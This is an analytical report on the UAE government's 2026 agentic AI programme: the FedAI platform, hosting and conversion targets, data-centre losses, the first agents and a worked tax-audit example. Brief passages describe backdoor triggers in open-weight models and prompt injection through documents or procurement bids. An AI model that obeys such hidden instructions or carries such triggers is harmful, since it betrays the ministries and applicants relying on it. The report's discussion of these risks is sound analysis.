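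AWS divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate sites with their own power, so that if one is destroyed the others can take over. The UAE region has three. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this plan failed because the strikes disabled two of the three zones at the same time. Customers who had spread their systems over two zones could lose both. Customers were also responsible for any backups in other regions.

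Six months later, on 15 September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that AWS could not restore data in Bahrain either, and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

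So in the UAE, data stored only in the one zone was permanently lost, but anyone with a copy elsewhere could recover it. None of these reports says whether any federal records were lost. The UAE was considering underground data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The government named AWS as a FedAI partner ten weeks after the company admitted the loss. The choice is understandable, because the drones could have hit a government building just as easily, and weak technology was not why they hit AWS. A ministry that kept everything on its own servers in one place would have been worse off than a careful AWS customer.

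The strikes show that FedAI's legal protection can conflict with its physical safety. Keeping all data inside the UAE protects it from foreign courts, but the country is small, and a single war can reach every part of it. The safest backup against drones is a copy abroad, where another country's law applies. Estonia dealt with this by keeping copies of its most important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, which has protection similar to an embassy's under an agreement between the two governments. Ukraine changed its law days before Russia's full-scale invasion so that the government could move data to clouds abroad. The UAE could make an agreement like Estonia's with a friendly state, or encrypt its backups before sending them abroad, which works well because no model needs to read a backup.

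The models are easier to replace than the licence register. Engineers can download an open-weight model again in a few hours, but the only copies of the register are the ones the government has stored.

### The 90% hosting target

The Cabinet's strategy calls for secure government infrastructure to host at least 90% of the agentic models and systems that federal entities use, according to Gulf News. The official wording is "adopt and use", which Gokulan simplifies to "deploy". Under either wording, how strict the target is in practice depends on how officials count models and systems.

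An agent has at least two parts: the software that keeps track of the task and the model that decides on the next step. The factory agent's software could run on a government server but send the lease and the licence to a model in Microsoft's cloud twenty times per renewal. The agent would then be inside government infrastructure if officials count the software, but outside it if they count the model. The published wording covers "models and systems", so both may have to be inside, but the government has not said how it will treat a mixed case.

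It also matters whether the 90% is a share of agents or of the work. A ministry with nine small agents on government servers and one large agent on a foreign cloud would meet the target by number of agents, even if the large one handled most of the cases. Counting requests, or counting only agents that use personal records, would better show how exposed the government is. The remaining 10% seems intended for cases where no suitable model can run on government servers. Those may well be the hardest tasks, for which ministries will want the strongest closed models.

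On a strict reading, the target pushes ministries towards models that can run on government machines, either open-weight models or closed ones whose developers agree to install them there. The UAE therefore faces an awkward choice, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

Running a Chinese model on a disconnected UAE server is less risky than many people suppose, because the model is a file of numbers and cannot send a lease to Beijing unless the software around it has an outside connection. The more realistic worry is how the model behaves. A developer could train it to act differently when it meets a certain phrase, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find such a trigger by examining the weights. Agents can also be hijacked by instructions hidden in the documents they read. In September 2025 the US government's Center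 for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. Newer models have since replaced that one, and the centre works for a government that competes with China, but FedAI's operators could repeat the test on any model they plan to offer.

The political risk may be greater. G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments to keep its access to American chips. Members of Congress who already distrust the arrangement would not like to learn that Emirati ministries run Chinese models on those chips, even if no rule forbids it.

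The UAE builds some of its own models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon series, and G42's Inception helped develop Jais, which specialises in Arabic. But the first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2025, was a further-trained version of a model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. A later version used a base model that the university had trained itself. So G42's break with Chinese suppliers did not extend to open-weight models, which can be used without a contract or a shareholding.

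Most ministry work probably does not need the best model. Checking whether the address on a lease matches the one on a licence is easy for a small model, and a local one with good Arabic may do it better than a larger foreign one. An investigation that draws on hundreds of documents is harder and may need a stronger model. A sensible FedAI would offer several models, publish how each performs on real government tasks in Arabic and English, and require ministries to explain why they need anything that runs outside the platform. It could then reach 90% without forcing the hardest work onto models that are not good enough.

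### One platform or many

Sharing a platform has security advantages. One skilled team can fix a flaw for everyone, whereas forty ministries with their own systems would fix it at different times, and a few would miss it. The government can also enforce the same rules on what agents may do and keep one set of records for investigators. A large common customer has more power to insist that suppliers process data locally or give notice before withdrawing a model.

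Everything on a shared platform can fail at once. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed a file store for civil servants that had no outside backup. The fire started during work on batteries and was not an attack.

FedAI could eventually matter as much to the UAE. Dubai Media Office reported that federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025, or about 840,000 a day. If only one in twenty depended on FedAI, a one-day outage would delay about 42,000 transactions. If the platform also supports Mira, as CairoScene expects, the public would notice an outage immediately.

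Attackers would also have more to gain from breaking into a shared platform. An intruder who took over the gateway might be able to read requests from many ministries or give their agents new instructions. The Cabinet's National Zero Trust Security Policy, approved on the same day as FedAI, could limit the damage if ministries follow it. Under "zero trust", a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. The factory agent could then open the licence register but not tax files, even if someone had hijacked it.

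A shared model can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. If forty ministries use the same model, they share its weaknesses. For example, if it confuses two common English spellings of an Arabic name, the same person could have trouble with a work permit, a tax return and a company licence in the same month. Each ministry would see an isolated error, and only someone looking across all of them would see the pattern. This is a good argument for keeping common records of what agents do.

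One platform is probably the better choice for a federal government of this size, since few of its ministries could secure an AI system alone. Ministries should share one set of rules and one point of access, but the infrastructure behind them should have at least one duplicate, far enough away that one attack is unlikely to destroy both. Ministries also need people who can do the agents' work by hand, such as renewing a factory's licence. Finding them is easy in the first year, when staff still remember how, but gets harder once agents have done the work for a while and those staff have moved to other jobs.

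## The target of half of government operations in two years

Staff will forget how to do their work sooner if ministries hand it to agents quickly, and the prime minister has set a fast pace. On 23 April 2026, he announced that half of the federal government would move to agentic AI within two years. According to the official text from Dubai Media Office, the move should lower operating costs, raise productivity and speed up services.

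During the two years, the government will also assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, "their speed in implementing the new standards", their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. None of these criteria measures whether services have improved. The announcement does mention "continuous performance and impact assessment" as a basis for extending the project, so results should matter at some point. But the criteria will probably make ministers worry more about moving too slowly than about making mistakes.

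Ministers have reason to take such assessments seriously, because they owe their posts to the president and the prime minister. In 2019 the prime minister published a list of the five best and five worst government service centres and ordered new managers for the worst.

### Changes of wording

Even the April text describes the target in several ways. The headline refers to "government sectors", the prime minister's statement to "sectors and services", and the project description to "sectors, services, and operations". In May the Cabinet gave ministries their roles in the project, and Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* added "at least". Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) gives a later version from a June workshop, and Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI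 conversion workshop* (2026) gives another from an August workshop.

| Date (2026) | What the government will convert | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 50% of "sectors, services, and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 12 May | 50% of "processes and services" | Dubai Media Office |
| 18 May | "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 19 June | 50% of "operations, procedures and services" | Sharjah24 |
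| 9 August | 50% of "operations, services and tasks" | Aletihad |
| 27 November | 50% of "sectors, services and processes" | Gokulan |

The changes in wording more likely reflect careless drafting than a decision by officials to narrow the target and then widen it again. The Arabic version of the 9 August release, which Al Bayan printed, has "operations, procedures and services" in its first paragraph and "sectors, services and operations" in its last. The writer apparently treated the phrases as interchangeable.

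The count depends on whether the unit is a service, an operation, a task or a sector. A service is something a member of the public applies for, such as a licence renewal. An operation can be internal, such as paying suppliers, and a task may be one step within it. "Sector" is the vaguest term. If a sector such as health counts as converted once a single agent works there, the government could reach half of its sectors quickly, since 50 federal entities each began building an agent in June.

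### When the two years end

The two-year deadline is 23 April 2028 if counted from the announcement. The government named the 17 partners on 27 November 2026, when about 30% of that time had passed and just under 17 months remained.

The April text does not give an end date, and some later statements seem to count the two years from a later start. Sharjah24 reported in June that the conversion would happen "within the next two years", which would run to June 2028. According to Al Bayan, Al Olama spoke in August of "the coming two years", which would run to August 2028. Both are probably loose wording. April 2028 is the fairest reading, because the prime minister said in April that the "defined timeline is two years" and tied the assessment of ministers to that period.

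### What would count as half

Suppose a government has 100 services. The ten busiest account for 80% of all transactions, and the other 90 split the rest equally, at about 0.22% each. These figures are invented, but governments commonly have a few heavily used services.

| Services converted | Share of services | Share of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 small ones | 50% | about 11% |
| The 10 busiest | 10% | 80% |
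| The 10 busiest and 40 small ones | 50% | about 89% |

If the target is measured by number of services, a government can report meeting it after converting 50 small services, even though nearly nine in ten transactions work as before. Converting the ten busiest services instead would change far more of what the public experiences but leave the government far short of the target.

The published totals would let the government measure its target by services or by transactions. Dubai Media Office reported 1,633 digital services and 308 million digital transactions for 2025, so half would be about 817 services or 154 million transactions. Starting from zero, ministries would have to convert more than one service a day, including weekends, to reach 817 in two years. Reaching 154 million transactions might take far fewer services if identity cards, visas and work permits make up a large share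 of the total, as seems likely. The government has not said whether it will use either total.

Internal operations are harder still to count because they have no natural unit. Paying the federal government's 80,000 employees could count as one operation a month or 80,000. Hours of staff time would be a better measure, but ministries would need to know how long each job took before they introduced agents.

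In a May speech reported in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026), Al Gergawi divided the project into five tracks with separate goals. One track is to move 50% of "institutional operations" to agents, with teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. Another is to move 50% of government services to agents. If those goals still hold, a ministry cannot make up for unchanged public services by automating its back office.

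The remaining tracks cover training, technology, and strategy and governance. The strategy track's goals concern the speed and quality of decisions, so it is unclear whether policy work counts towards the target. In August officials were still discussing how to list and classify the strategic tasks that federal entities perform, according to Al Bayan. webindia123's English-language *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) mentions "task classification frameworks" but does not describe them.

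The May framework leaves open whether each entity must reach 50% or only the federal government as a whole. Each entity forms a team, headed by its minister or director, to set the entity's targets and indicators. That makes sense for planning, since a tax authority and a culture ministry do different work. But if one entity counts transactions and another counts procedures, their results can't be added into a total for the whole government.

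The total number of services can also change during the two years. If agents handle 40 of a government's 100 services, and the government then abolishes 20 of the others because nobody uses them, the agents' share rises from 40% to 50% without any new agents. Abolishing unused services is worthwhile, and the April Cabinet meeting adopted a code meant to simplify procedures. The first services chosen for the project come in "bundles", and merging five services into one also changes the count. Measuring progress against a fixed list of services from April 2026 would prevent most of this confusion.

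Agents may also handle only part of a service. In the factory example, an agent might renew licences when the address is unchanged and pass every other case to staff. If unchanged addresses account for 70% of renewals, officials could count the whole service towards the target, 70% of it or none of it. Counting the cases that agents finish would be the most informative, and the ministry's software should record them anyway.

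### How autonomous a service must be

The definition of "agentic" could change the result as much as the counting method. The April text sets a strict definition, under which agents act and decide on their own. In September Al Bayan still described the target as "self-executing and self-leading" models, but the same article said systems would take on a growing range of tasks and government would move gradually towards proactive services. The Arabic release of 9 August is looser and says half of government will move to models "supported by" agentic AI.

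The service design guide that the national committee issued in August comes closer to a usable test. Emarat Al Youm's *دليل موحد لتصميم الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026) describes services that understand users, respond to their needs and complete requests on their behalf. This would exclude a chatbot that only explains the forms. But the description mainly concerns the applicant's side of the transaction, so a service would arguably pass if an agent did all of the factory owner's paperwork and an official still made the decision.

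The committee has technical and operational criteria for deciding which systems are agentic, and ministries are to apply them to their own systems, according to Al Bayan's report on the August workshop. The criteria are not public. Self-assessment is quick, and the staff who run a system usually know it best, but those staff answer to a minister who is assessed on adoption.

The share of services that counts as converted depends on how independently the AI must act. In another invented example, 60 of 100 services use AI. The AI only makes suggestions in 30 of them, acts after an official approves in 20, and acts alone in 10. The government has converted 60% of its services if any use of AI counts, 30% if the AI must take action, and 10% if it must act without approval.

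Ministries would get credit for relabelling software they already have if the threshold for autonomy were low. A high threshold may be worse, because ministries would have a reason to remove an official's approval just to make a service count. It would be better to count all 60 services and publish how much each agent may do alone, so that ministries gain nothing by dropping a useful check.

### Faster and more accurate

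The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November has goals for results as well as adoption. The prime minister's post about it, printed in Al Bayan, contains no figures, but Gokulan lists several. In addition to its training and hosting goals, the government aims to cut the time needed "to complete government operations and develop strategies" by at least 50% and to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%.

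#### Time

The time goal is the clearer of the two, but its meaning depends on whose time officials measure. A licence renewal may take an official twenty minutes of work but still take six days, because the file spends most of that time in a queue. An agent that halves the official's work saves the ministry money, but the factory owner may not notice. The owner cares about the six-day wait and perhaps the evening spent looking for the lease.

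Averages can also hide longer waits for some applicants. Suppose that 90% of applications are simple and take four days, while 10% are difficult and take 20. The average is 5.6 days. If an agent finishes the simple ones at once and the difficult ones slow to 26 days, perhaps because fewer staff are left to deal with them, the average falls by 54%, to 2.6 days. The ministry meets the goal even though people with difficult cases wait six days longer. Publishing waiting times for the slowest tenth of cases would show these longer waits.

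In May, Al Gergawi had set the strategy track a goal of making complex decisions ten times as fast, which means in 90% less time. The November figure for developing strategies is at least 50% less time. These may be different goals, because developing a strategy is not the same as making a decision. If they are the same, the government has relaxed the goal considerably, which is reasonable because consulting the people affected by a policy takes weeks however fast the software is.

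#### Quality and accuracy

"Improve by 90%" is ambiguous when applied to accuracy. For example, a ministry that gets 10% of its cases wrong makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 licence renewals, so its accuracy is 90%.

| Reading of "90% better" | Result | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall by 90% | 10 errors in 1,000; accuracy 99% | Yes, but demanding |
| Accuracy rises by 90% of its present level | Accuracy 171% | No |
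| Accuracy rises by 90 percentage points | Accuracy 180% | No |
| Accuracy reaches 90% | 100 errors in 1,000, as now | Yes, with no improvement |
| 90% of outputs become better | Any number of errors | Yes, even if each output improves only slightly |

The first reading is the most sensible. The second is possible only for a ministry whose present accuracy is below about 53%, because multiplying anything higher by 1.9 gives more than 100%. Al Gergawi's speech in May doesn't settle which reading is meant. He promised a "100 per cent improvement" in the accuracy and quality of decisions, which would mean no mistakes at all if read as a cut in errors. "Quality" is even less clearly defined. A ministry could measure it by user satisfaction, but that was already 92% for priority services in 2025, so it could not rise by 90%.

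Even under the sensible reading, people who know the right answers would have to check the agent's decisions carefully. Complaints would miss many errors, especially mistaken approvals, which applicants have little reason to report. Reviewers would have to decide a fairly large random sample of cases again without seeing the agent's answers. One error in 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate from almost zero to more than 5%. Ten errors in 1,000 cases narrow the range to roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, enough to show a large improvement on a 10% error rate.

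### Baseline and audit

All of these goals need a baseline, and the government has not published one. It probably has much of the data from the survey ministries carried out in the first phase, but Middle East AI News does not report how many services the survey covered, how many already used AI or how long they took.

In September the prime minister said that the government's annual meetings, planned for 8 to 10 November, would review how entities were using AI. But neither Al Bayan's account of the Cabinet meeting on 25 November nor Gokulan's article two days later reports what share of government operations had been converted to AI agents.

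No independent audit of the target is public either. Less than a third of the two years has passed, so it may be too early for one, but auditors will need records from before agents replaced the old procedures. A ministry that starts measuring its error rate only after the switch may have to reconstruct the earlier rate from old files, or guess.

On 12 May Al Gergawi said his team was still identifying the "requirements and mechanisms" for reaching 50%, according to Dubai Media Office. Eight days later he told senior officials at a government retreat, "I am confident we will exceed that."

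### The bodies aiming for 75%

Two central bodies announced higher targets in June, at a Dubai workshop for 600 of their employees. According to Sharjah24, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75% of its "operations and specialised functions" through assessment, staff training, pilots and then full rollout. Sheikh Mansour directed the Presidential Court to convert 75% of its services within two years. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* applies the 75% target to operations, services and specialised functions at both bodies. In Sharjah24's report, the two pledges cover different things, so the figures may not be comparable.

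The higher targets come from the bodies headed by Al Gergawi and Sheikh Mansour, who lead the project. This may help, because a minister will find it harder to call 50% impossible when the people asking for it have promised more. Those bodies will also run into any flaws in the approach early.

But reaching 75% there would not show that 50% is realistic elsewhere. Much of the two bodies' work is preparing papers, following up decisions and supporting senior officials, and a person usually sees an agent's draft before it affects anyone outside. A ministry that issues work permits handles far more cases, and its mistakes can harm applicants directly. If officials count transactions with the public, the two bodies also probably add little to the federal total.

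The ministry is offering its staff a "Top 3 AI Agents Award" for agents that deliver "measurable impact", and the Presidential Court planned a matching scheme for its own staff. Measurable impact is a better criterion than speed of adoption, provided the judges ask for figures from before and after an agent is introduced. Al Gergawi also said in May that AI training would count in promotions, appointments and performance evaluation for federal employees. Ambitious officials now have good career reasons to take a course and build an agent. It is less clear what they would gain by testing an agent for three months and recommending against it, although that may save the government more money than a mediocre agent would.

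### Whether a hard deadline helps

The best argument for a deadline is that ministries depend on each other. The factory agent can retrieve a new lease only if the body that holds it shares its records, and that body gains little from doing so. Each ministry can reasonably wait for the others unless they all have the same deadline, which also lets the Cabinet ask every minister the same question at the same time.

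The short deadline also forced the Cabinet to choose a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public within a month of the announcement. With a ten-year plan, the government might have written a long strategy and deployed very few agents by 2028.

Britain set a similar but smaller target in 2013, when its government gave departments 400 days to rebuild 25 heavily used public services online. Some services missed the deadline, but most were open to the public by spring 2015. The list of services was short and public, so anyone could check which had changed. The UAE has not published a similar list for its 50% target.

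The argument against the deadline is that officials will raise the count in the easiest way, by converting small, simple services first and leaving the busy ones for later. That is sensible for the first six months, when mistakes are likely and should affect few people, but by 2028 it would leave most of the public's transactions unchanged. The deadline may also undermine pilots. On the day it launched the project, the Cabinet approved a guide that tells ministries to carry out feasibility studies and test digital projects before expanding them. If a ministry's pilot goes badly in January 2028, it will have three months left and will have to choose between following the guide and meeting the deadline.

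England's hospitals show that a target can do good and distort behaviour at the same time. In the 2000s the government required emergency departments to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Long waits fell sharply. But the number of patients leaving the department jumped in the last few minutes before the limit, and staff probably moved some of them to meet the target.

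On balance, a deadline seems worth having, because dozens of federal bodies rarely share data without pressure from the top. But two years is a short time for handing difficult decisions to AI agents, and the target would be safer if ministers could miss it for a good reason, such as an error rate that was still too high. The government could allow this by assessing ministers on waiting times and errors as well as speed of adoption. It would also need to define "half" soon, because officials who choose the definition in early 2028 will already know which version gives the best result.

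## Agents launched so far, from tax audits to the Cabinet

The government launched its first four AI agents on 20 May 2026 at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. It had set the target less than four weeks earlier. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the agents cover procurement, tax auditing, technical support and "customer happiness", the UAE government's usual term for customer service.

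### The first four agents

The official text gives each agent about one sentence, without any measured result.

| Agent | Announced purpose | Acts or assists? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Supports procurement teams and speeds up the search for suppliers | Assists | None |
| Tax auditing | Improves data verification and tax reviews | Unclear, probably assists | None |
| Customer happiness | Gives service staff quick access to information | Assists | None |
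| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps technical teams solve problems | Probably both | None |

The customer happiness agent is the clearest case of an assistant. It helps "service agents", who are human employees. If a factory owner phones to ask why a licence renewal failed, the employee can find the rule about leases sooner, but the owner still has to submit the missing form. A good search tool might do the same job. The committee's August design guide describes services that complete a request on the applicant's behalf, which this agent apparently does not do.

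The procurement agent also works for staff. It might draft a tender, find suppliers and compare their bids, but the announcement does not mention placing orders. Letting it place orders would be risky because outsiders with money at stake write the documents it reads. A bidder could hide an instruction to the agent in a bid or learn which wording it ranks highly.

The technical support agent is the only one of the four whose description, "manages IT services", suggests that it acts independently. It could reset a password or restart a server by itself. IT support is a reasonable place to start with independent agents, because staff quickly notice if a system still doesn't work. However, an agent that can restart servers needs wide access to them, and an intruder who took over the agent would have the same access.

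The government has not named the bodies that run the agents or the companies that built them. "Launched" could mean that hundreds of employees use an agent every day, or that officials demonstrated it on stage. Middle East AI News called the four agents "operational" in September, but gave no figures on their use.

According to the official text, the tax agent is "significantly improving" compliance and the speed of audits, but nobody could have measured that on launch day. The National reported more cautiously that the agent "is expected to improve" both.

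ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, gave more figures at the same retreat than the federal government did. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the federal industry minister, said it had more than 115 agents in areas such as finance, procurement and auditing. ADNOC had also trained 20,000 employees to build AI models for their own jobs, and 3,000 of those models were in use. These figures measure adoption, but not how often the agents were wrong or whether they saved money. ADNOC is not a federal entity, so its agents do not count towards the 50% target.

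### A tax audit from start to finish

The tax auditing agent could affect the public most, because an audit can leave a taxpayer owing more. It presumably works for the Federal Tax Authority, which carries out federal tax audits. By April 2026 the authority had 743,000 registrants for corporate tax and 587,000 for value added tax (VAT), according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). Maktoum.ae is the website of Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister, who chairs the authority's board.

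At that meeting on 30 April, Sheikh Maktoum told the authority to begin preparing for agentic AI. The government launched the tax agent 20 days later, so either its developers had started well before the order or the agent was still quite limited in May.

Suppose the factory that moved also bought a machine for its new site. The machine cost 2 million dirhams plus 5% VAT, and the factory reclaimed the 100,000 dirhams of VAT. The factory, the machine and the agent's actions are invented, but the legal rules come from a summary of UAE audit law by Fiscal Requirements, a website on tax compliance.

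The authority first has to choose whom to audit. In this example, the agent compares the factory's return with its earlier ones and flags it because the refund is ten times the usual size. The authority's director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, listed risk assessment and data analysis among its uses of AI, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Federal Tax Authority Harnesses AI to Overhaul Tax Services*. Whether the agent launched in May selects returns for audit this way is not public.

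By law, the business then normally gets ten business days' notice of the audit, which can take place on site or remotely. An agent could draft the notice and request the records, but the law reserves a few decisions for people. An unannounced visit requires a suspicion of evasion and the director-general's consent, and entering a home requires approval from the Public Prosecution.

The agent then reads the factory's invoices. It checks each supplier's tax number, recalculates the VAT and looks for the same sale in the supplier's return. This step is the closest to the official description, which refers to data verification. The invoice for the machine shows the factory's new address, while the tax register still has the old one. The agent has to work out whether the buyer is this factory or another company with a similar name. It wrongly decides that the buyer is the other company and marks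 the 100,000 dirhams as reclaimed without a valid invoice.

It then calculates the tax due, looks up the penalty and drafts a letter. Even if it does all of this correctly, the letter will still demand money that the factory does not owe.

The law gives the factory a chance to correct the mistake. It can provide clarification and more evidence, get copies of the documents under review, and have a lawyer or a tax agent represent it. (A tax agent is a licensed human adviser, and the authority had 936 on its register in April.) The owner sends the new lease. A human auditor who compares the lease with the invoice would probably drop the claim within five minutes. But if the reply goes back to the same AI agent, the agent may treat the lease as more evidence that there are two companies.

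It is unclear who makes the final decision. Sheikh Maktoum spoke in April of systems "capable of making highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed", which sounds like automatic assessments. He also said staff would concentrate on planning, oversight and innovation. "Oversight" could mean that an auditor approves every bill or that a manager looks at monthly statistics.

A sensible rule would require an auditor to open the original documents before the authority demands any money. The agent could close audits that find nothing wrong, with staff checking a random sample, because a mistake there costs the treasury some revenue but does not charge a business money it does not owe. Who would have to compensate the factory for a wrong bill is a separate legal question.

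The closest thing to a published performance figure is the wait for tourists' VAT refunds. The National's *UAE's new AI platform to slash VAT refund time for tourists* (2026) reported in October that refunds had been taking up to nine days and would in future take one. This is a promise about speed, and refunding shoppers is much easier than auditing a factory. There is no sign that the platform uses the tax auditing agent.

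### How small errors add up

The factory's audit went wrong at one step out of perhaps 20. An agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail often at long tasks. If steps fail independently and nobody checks anything along the way, the chance that all of them succeed is

*P* = *r*ⁿ

where *r* is the reliability of one step and *n* is the number of steps. For 20 steps at 99%, this gives 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

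| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If the tax authority audited 1% of VAT registrants in a year (an invented rate), it would carry out 5,870 audits. If each audit had 20 steps and each step were 99% reliable, about 1,070 audits would contain at least one error. At 99.9% reliability per step, about 116 would.

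Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. Some errors are harmless, and a good agent notices some of its own mistakes and tries again. Errors also tend to cluster. For example, an agent might fail often on companies that have moved and rarely on others. More audits may then be free of errors than the formula predicts, but companies that have moved will keep getting the wrong bills. Results can also be worse than predicted, because one bad step can make later ones harder, as when an agent starts looking for evidence about a company that doesn't exist.

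If a check catches and corrects nine out of ten errors at each step, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the success rate for 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%. Many of these checks don't need AI. For example, an ordinary program can recalculate the VAT on every invoice.

Human attention is better spent on judgements, such as whether two addresses belong to one company. The timing of the review also matters, because an auditor who sees only the final letter has to find errors from all 20 steps at once, and the letter will read just as well if the agent identified the wrong factory.

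### What tests of agents found in 2026

Agents have become very good at routine customer service, at least in simulations. In τ²-bench, a test from the AI company Sierra, an agent has to help a simulated customer while following a company's rules. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 99% of the telecoms tasks and 92% of the retail ones. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks in the original version of the test.

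Results for longer office work varied far more. In January the company Mercor released APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. Agents have to find what they need among many files and applications. The best model at the time completed 24% of the tasks on the first attempt. In March OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten human professionals in 83% of comparisons in GDPval, its own test of work from 44 occupations.

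The difference is mostly in what the tests require. In GDPval the model receives the relevant files and produces one document or spreadsheet, which experts compare with a professional's version. In APEX-Agents the agent has to search for the evidence, and missing a single criterion counts as a failure. A tax audit is closer to APEX-Agents, because the evidence is in many places and one error makes the assessment wrong.

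Developers have since released much stronger models, so agents launched today should do better than these figures suggest, but it is harder to tell whether they are equally consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which it defined to include getting the same result when repeating a task and coping with small changes in its wording. Consistency matters a lot to a tax authority because two factories with the same documents should get the same answer.

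None of these tests used Emirati tax records. The authority could run its own test by giving the agent a few hundred closed audits, in Arabic and English, and comparing its conclusions with the auditors'. Experienced auditors would need to review every disagreement, because the agent will sometimes be right. It would then be useful to compare the agent's error rate with the auditors' own.

### Ninety days for 50 federal entities

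Three weeks after launching the four agents, the government asked the rest of the federal bodies to follow. On 10 June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs brought more than 300 people from 50 entities to a workshop in Dubai. According to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026), which has the fullest version of the official text, each entity had to choose one service or operation for agentic AI and take it through three phases in 90 days. Al Bayan's headline has "more than 50" ministries and entities, so the number of projects due is slightly uncertain.

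#### What entities should choose

Participants discussed several criteria for choosing an operation:

- how many transactions it involves each year, and how often they occur
- how many people or businesses it serves, and which kinds
- whether its procedures are clear and written down, and its data up to date
- how far it is already automated
- the likely effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction

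These criteria favour busy, well-documented work, where an agent is most likely to succeed. They would also count against the easy strategy of converting dozens of little-used services. But the published list doesn't include the harm a mistake would cause. Work permits and staff parking could score equally well on clear procedures and good data, although wrongly refusing a work permit can leave someone without a job.

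A separate group of more than 140 officials identified ten priority areas for internal operations. The official text lists nine: staffing, purchasing, finance and administration, legislation, internal audit, IT, communications, facilities management and maintenance, and processes that all ministries share. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* lists maintenance separately from facilities management, which makes ten.

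Most of this work is out of public view, and its mistakes mainly affect the government itself. Internal audit needs more care than the rest. If ministries use agents both to make purchases and to audit them, the auditing agent may miss the purchasing agent's errors when both run on the same model.

#### A service or a plan

The official text contradicts itself on what was due after 90 days. It requires entities to select a service "to be launched within 90 days" and repeats at the end that they should launch within the set time. Yet none of its three phases includes building, testing or running an agent. The entity chooses the service in the exploration phase and works out the new procedure in the design phase. The third phase, implementation planning, covers "defining application requirements and initial execution plans".

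News reports did not settle whether entities must fully launch an agentic AI service or only begin to implement one. Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026) gives a shorter account of the same phases and omits the requirement to launch. Middle East AI News wrote of a "full agentic AI service launch" in one paragraph, but elsewhere in the same article described entities as only beginning to implement one.

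The stated goal was a working service, but the schedule only led to a plan, and later events suggest that most entities produced a plan. The 90 days ended on 8 September. According to the Arabic text in Al Bayan, Sheikh Mansour's council met the next day to review projects from ministries and federal entities that "will be launched" in the coming implementation phase. The text does not include the number of entities that finished on time or the name of any that had already launched an agent.

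The rest of the timetable fits this reading. The national committee issued its guide to designing agentic services in late August, more than 70 days into the 90-day period, when most teams should have been finishing their designs. In October the government opened a laboratory to help ministries create services "enhanced" with agentic AI, Emarat Al Youm reported. The Cabinet did not approve FedAI, the platform these agents are supposed to run on, until 25 November.

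Ninety days is a reasonable time for choosing and redesigning a service. Launching one that affects the public in that time would have been reckless, because the entities had no shared platform and, for most of the period, no guide. They were probably right not to rush. But outsiders can't tell a careful delay from a failed project, because the government didn't publish the list of chosen services or their launch dates.

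### AI in policymaking

Meanwhile, the government had extended the project to its own policymaking, where several systems and programmes with easily confused names now overlap.

| System or programme | Start | What AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted lawmaking | Approved April 2025 | Finds problems in laws, suggests changes, drafts text | Cabinet and the later stages of lawmaking |
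| National AI System | Due from January 2026 | Advises the Cabinet and federal boards | Cabinet and boards |
| Strategic track | August 2026 | Supports planning, forecasting and policy work | Officials and ministers |
| Cabinet AI Adviser | Approved September 2026 | Assesses proposals, recommends, follows up | Cabinet |

According to the published descriptions, AI does not make the final decision in any of these cases. They differ in how close AI comes to making the decision and in how easily a minister could tell that its advice was wrong.

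#### The strategic track

More than 100 federal officials attended the August workshop that opened the strategic track. According to webindia123, the track has seven pillars: strategies and projects, forecasting and intelligence, policy, the structure and governance of public bodies, their performance, the country's competitiveness, and innovation. For example, an agent might scan foreign news for risks to food imports, warn that a ministry is missing its targets, or compare the UAE with other countries in international rankings.

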